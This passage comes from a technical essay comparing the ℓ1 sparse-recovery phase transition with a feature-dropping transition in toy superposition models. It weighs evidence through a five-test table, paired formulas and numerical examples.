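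Every other exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave the same kind of solution. The standard deviation of the error across features was between 3% and 5% of its mean, compared with about 100% for squared errors. They attribute this to higher powers penalising large errors more, which favours handling all features moderately well over ignoring some.

The network trained on squared errors dropped features even though only two were active on average. ℓ1 minimisation can recover a signed vector of 100 entries, about 19 of them nonzero, from 50 random measurements, so the recovery limit does not explain why the network dropped features. But this network applies its ReLU in the hidden layer and has a linear readout, so the result does not show how the toy model's critical width would change. Guo and colleagues leave open whether their transition occurs with other losses and architectures.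 In small toy models, the activation function can change both the position of a boundary and whether there is a jump.

### Five tests of a match

| Test | ℓ1 recovery | Large toy model | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the change sudden or continuous in the limit? | The success rate jumps, while the average error rises continuously | The represented fraction reaches 1 continuously | Partial match | Theory by Ramezanali and colleagues; theory and training runs by Guo and colleagues |
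| Does it narrow as N grows? | Yes, as N^(−1/2) | No published test | Unknown | Experiments at three sizes by Donoho and Tanner |
| Do the active values matter? | Not for the position of the boundary | Yes, a wider spread lowers the critical width | Mismatch | Proof for ℓ1; training runs at k = 16 by Guo and colleagues |
| Do the activation function and loss matter? | Not once ℓ1 minimisation is the decoder, but other decoders have other boundaries | Probably | Probable mismatch | Small toy models; the related network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim |
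| Does it concern the whole vector or single features? | Both, at the same boundary | Single features, with errors on both sides | Mismatch, but smaller than it first seemed | Error calculations by Ramezanali and colleagues; feature lengths measured by Guo and colleagues |

The second test is feasible, because Guo and colleagues trained networks with between 1,000 and 65,536 features. But they show the transition only at N = 10,000, and their tests at other sizes concern the loss and the interference. The small toy models can't replace this test, because their jumps occur even when N is small.

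### The case for a common mechanism

The best evidence for a real link is that the two boundaries come from almost the same formula. For nonnegative vectors, the recovery limit is

$$m=N\,\min_\tau\bigl[(1-p)\,g(\tau)+p\,(1+\tau^2)\bigr]$$

and the sharper estimate of the toy model's critical width is

$$m^*\approx 2N\,\min_\beta\Bigl[g(\beta)+p\Bigl(1+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

Both formulas balance the error on inactive features, in the term with g, against the error on active ones. The toy model's formula has β²/4 in place of τ² because the model can lengthen its feature directions. The factor of 2 appears because the model can also drop features.

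The message-passing algorithm starts with an estimate of zero for every entry, which has about the same error as a network that drops every feature. Its first round is the toy model's readout. In the weak-interference approximation, and with the same freedom to lengthen the directions, this round improves on the zero estimate exactly when m exceeds the equal-cost width.

The recovery limit is the width above which further rounds of the recovery algorithm reduce the error to zero. The toy model therefore has to solve the same denoising problem in a single round.

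Guo and colleagues suggest a link through the decoder instead. Citing Ivanitskiy and colleagues' work on single ReLU readouts, they remark that the width at which one thresholding step stops decoding a fixed set of directions is also the width below which full representation stops being worthwhile. This is plausible as a statement about growth rates. If interference is too strong for a threshold to separate active from inactive features, giving every feature a direction does little to reduce the loss.

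### The case against

The remark about thresholding is not exactly true of the boundary. For N = 10,000 and k = 50, one threshold needs about 2,500 dimensions to identify all the active features reliably, more than nine times the estimated critical width. At m = 265, if the directions are random, every active value is 1, and the threshold is set to give as many false positives as false negatives, it misses about 33 of the 50 active features and marks about 33 inactive ones as active. The toy model tolerates this because a weak or misplaced output may add less to the squared error than dropping a feature would.

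The growth rates also agree only if active features make up a shrinking share of the total. At a fixed density, the critical width is proportional to N, while the width required for one threshold to identify every active feature grows as N log N. At p = 0.005, the second width is about 9 times the first at N = 10,000 and about 17 times at N = 1,000,000.

The two boundaries also depend on different stages of the denoising process. Near the end of a successful recovery, the interference is tiny compared with almost every active value, so the exact values no longer matter. The toy model's single round happens while the interference is still strong, so its result depends on the active values and on how the loss weights large and small errors. This difference explains the mismatches in the table better than a common boundary would.

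The toy model can also change its matrix, so it may keep features that a decoder could not recover exactly, or drop features that the decoder could recover. If the sharper estimates are accurate, a network with 50 active features and a width of 290 should represent every feature, although ℓ1 minimisation with random directions would usually fail at that width. With 200 active features and a width of 890, the trained network should drop some features, even though ℓ1 minimisation with random directions would usually succeed.
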